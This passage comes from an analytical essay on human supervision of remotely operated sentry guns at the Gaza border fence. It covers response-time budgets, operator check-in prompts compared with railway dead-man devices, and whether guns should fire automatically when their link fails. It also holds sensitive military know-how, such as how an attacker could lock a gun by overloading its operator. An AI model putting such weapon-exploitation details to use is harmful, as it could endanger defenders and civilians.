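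| Soldiers dress, collect weapons and drive to the place | 7 minutes |
| Total | 11½ minutes |

The soldiers arrive with half a minute to spare only because the figure walked. The time they have depends on the depth of open ground in front of the fence. The army's inquiry into the fighting at Kibbutz Nirim found that the zone Palestinians could not enter had shrunk over the years from a kilometre to 100 metres, according to Ynet's *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through*. A person walks 100 metres in just over a minute, which leaves too little time for most of these steps.

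Whoever takes over also needs to know the current situation. An operator in another control room may receive the video within seconds but not know that a patrol changed its route at 3 a.m. The patrol map and the list of camera faults should be open at the backup console before anything fails. At Be'eri, according to The Times of Israel, many troops gathered outside the kibbutz without immediately joining the fight, because coordination was poor and some were waiting for their commanders.

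Operators need recent practice in manual control, some of it at night. On each watch, with the firing circuit cut, an operator could switch off the tracker for ten minutes and follow a colleague along the fence by hand.

If time, a current picture, recent practice and people nearby are each available nine times in ten, and independently of one another, all four are available together only about two times in three:

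*0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66*

In practice, the weapon, the link and the operator tend to fail together. At four in the morning, for example, the operator may be slow, the map out of date and the reserve asleep. On 7 October 2023, the Israeli army was short of time, information and people at once, and its leaders did not immediately understand that the Gaza Division had collapsed.

### Asking the operator to check in

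A post can detect a missing operator before an engagement by requiring the operator to respond to regular prompts. If nobody responds, the weapon moves to a safe state and an alarm calls someone else. No armed sentry system is publicly known to work this way. The closest example in weapons law is a rule that some landmines scattered from a distance must destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period. However, these mines only run on a timer, with no way for an operator to confirm that they are still in charge.

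Railways have used the idea for much longer. On many trains a light or buzzer prompts the driver at intervals, and the brakes come on if the driver doesn't respond. Working the controls usually counts as a response, so a busy driver gets fewer prompts.

The benefit depends on the gun's mode. In approval mode the gun already holds fire while its operator sleeps, so a check-in mainly helps by waking the operator or bringing a replacement. In veto mode it can save a life by locking the gun. It still leaves gaps. If prompts come every ten minutes and the operator nods off just after answering one, the gun has no supervisor for ten minutes. With ten false alerts spread at random over an eight-hour night, the chance that at least one arrives in that gap is

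*1 − e^(−10 × 10/480) ≈ 0.19*

or nearly one in five. A check-in therefore doesn't make veto mode safe against people.

An enemy can also exploit a gun that locks when its operator misses a prompt. Unlike a stopped train, which is usually safe, a locked gun leaves the fence undefended, and an attacker could lock it by keeping the operator too busy to answer. Ordinary work at the console should therefore count as an answer. Nothing visible from outside should reveal that the gun has locked, and a missed prompt should alert a rested colleague and the soldiers on site, so that the soldiers are already moving if the cause turns out to be an attack.

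A check-in that reports to a distant headquarters might also reveal a wider disaster. One unanswered prompt probably means the operator is asleep, but if ten posts stop responding within a few minutes, something worse has almost certainly happened. Such a signal might have helped on 7 October, but that is only a guess, because the army discounted many other warnings.

The crew may also learn to answer alertness checks by reflex. A train driver can cancel a buzzer while barely awake, and older devices that relied on a pedal could fail to detect even an incapacitated driver. Near Waterfall in Australia in 2003, a train driver had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs held down the pedal that should have released and stopped the train. It derailed, killing seven people. A guard on the train could also have applied the brake but did not do so in time.

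An "I am here" button at a sentry post works like that pedal. A better prompt requires the operator to look at something and report it, such as where the patrol is now or how many people are visible on the second camera. Reporting the patrol's position also keeps the map up to date. But operators would resent 48 such prompts in an eight-hour watch, and crews soon find ways round devices they resent. Two operators sharing the watch could take turns answering, with prompts at irregular intervals and further apart in the daytime.

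### The case for automatic fire when the link is lost

In missile defence, holding fire can be the more dangerous default. A missile may arrive in seconds, before anyone can restore a link or wake a replacement. If a ship's guns stopped firing whenever communications failed, an enemy would attack the communications first. The machine can identify a missile by its speed and path, since few harmless objects fly straight at a warship that fast. A missile that gets through may kill much of the crew, while an unnecessary burst over open sea usually hurts nobody. Defenders of automatic fire also argue that a person has still exercised judgement, because the captain chose the setting, the sector and the speed limits beforehand.

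This argument is strong for a last-ditch gun such as Phalanx. It is weaker for Patriot, because friendly aircraft fly through the area Patriot guards. But Hawley's complaint that Patriot became nearly useless once its crews had to ask permission to fire supports the argument.

Only the point about the enemy's incentives applies fully at a fence, because there are often minutes to spare and farmers, smugglers and refugees approach as well as the enemy.

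Suppose the link at the invented post drops for an hour at a time, at random, and the gun then shoots at everything the software labels an armed intruder. Over 80 such hours, equal to ten eight-hour nights, there would be about one armed intruder and 100 false alerts, ten of them caused by people carrying tools. The gun would fire at ten harmless people for every armed intruder.

A defender of automatic fire could reply that outages are not random, since an attacker may cut the link on purpose. That is true, but accidents are probably much more common. If the link fails by accident 50 times a year and an attack cuts it once in ten years, 500 outages in every 501 are accidents. A dead link is therefore a good reason to wake some soldiers and a very poor reason to shoot. (Waking them every week for nothing would teach them to ignore the alarm, so the army should also buy a more reliable link.)

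The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons set a similar limit for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed, such a weapon was not allowed to select its own targets, but it could still engage targets an operator had already selected. Even this is risky when the target is a person. An operator might approve a shot at a man with a rifle a second before the link fails, and the man might then throw down the rifle and raise his hands. At a sentry post, an approval should expire within seconds, and the gun should lock if it loses contact before firing.

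Automatic fire would not have helped the Gaza towers that the attackers had disabled, because their guns couldn't shoot in any mode. The guns that still worked needed people to identify targets. The lookout who fired at the Humvee had to recognise that an Israeli army vehicle was carrying gunmen, on a day when other vehicles were taking hostages in the same direction.

A base that faces both rockets and intruders can use a different default for each. A gun that fires only at incoming projectiles, like Centurion, could keep firing at them automatically after losing its link, while the gun covering the fence stays locked until someone can see who is there.
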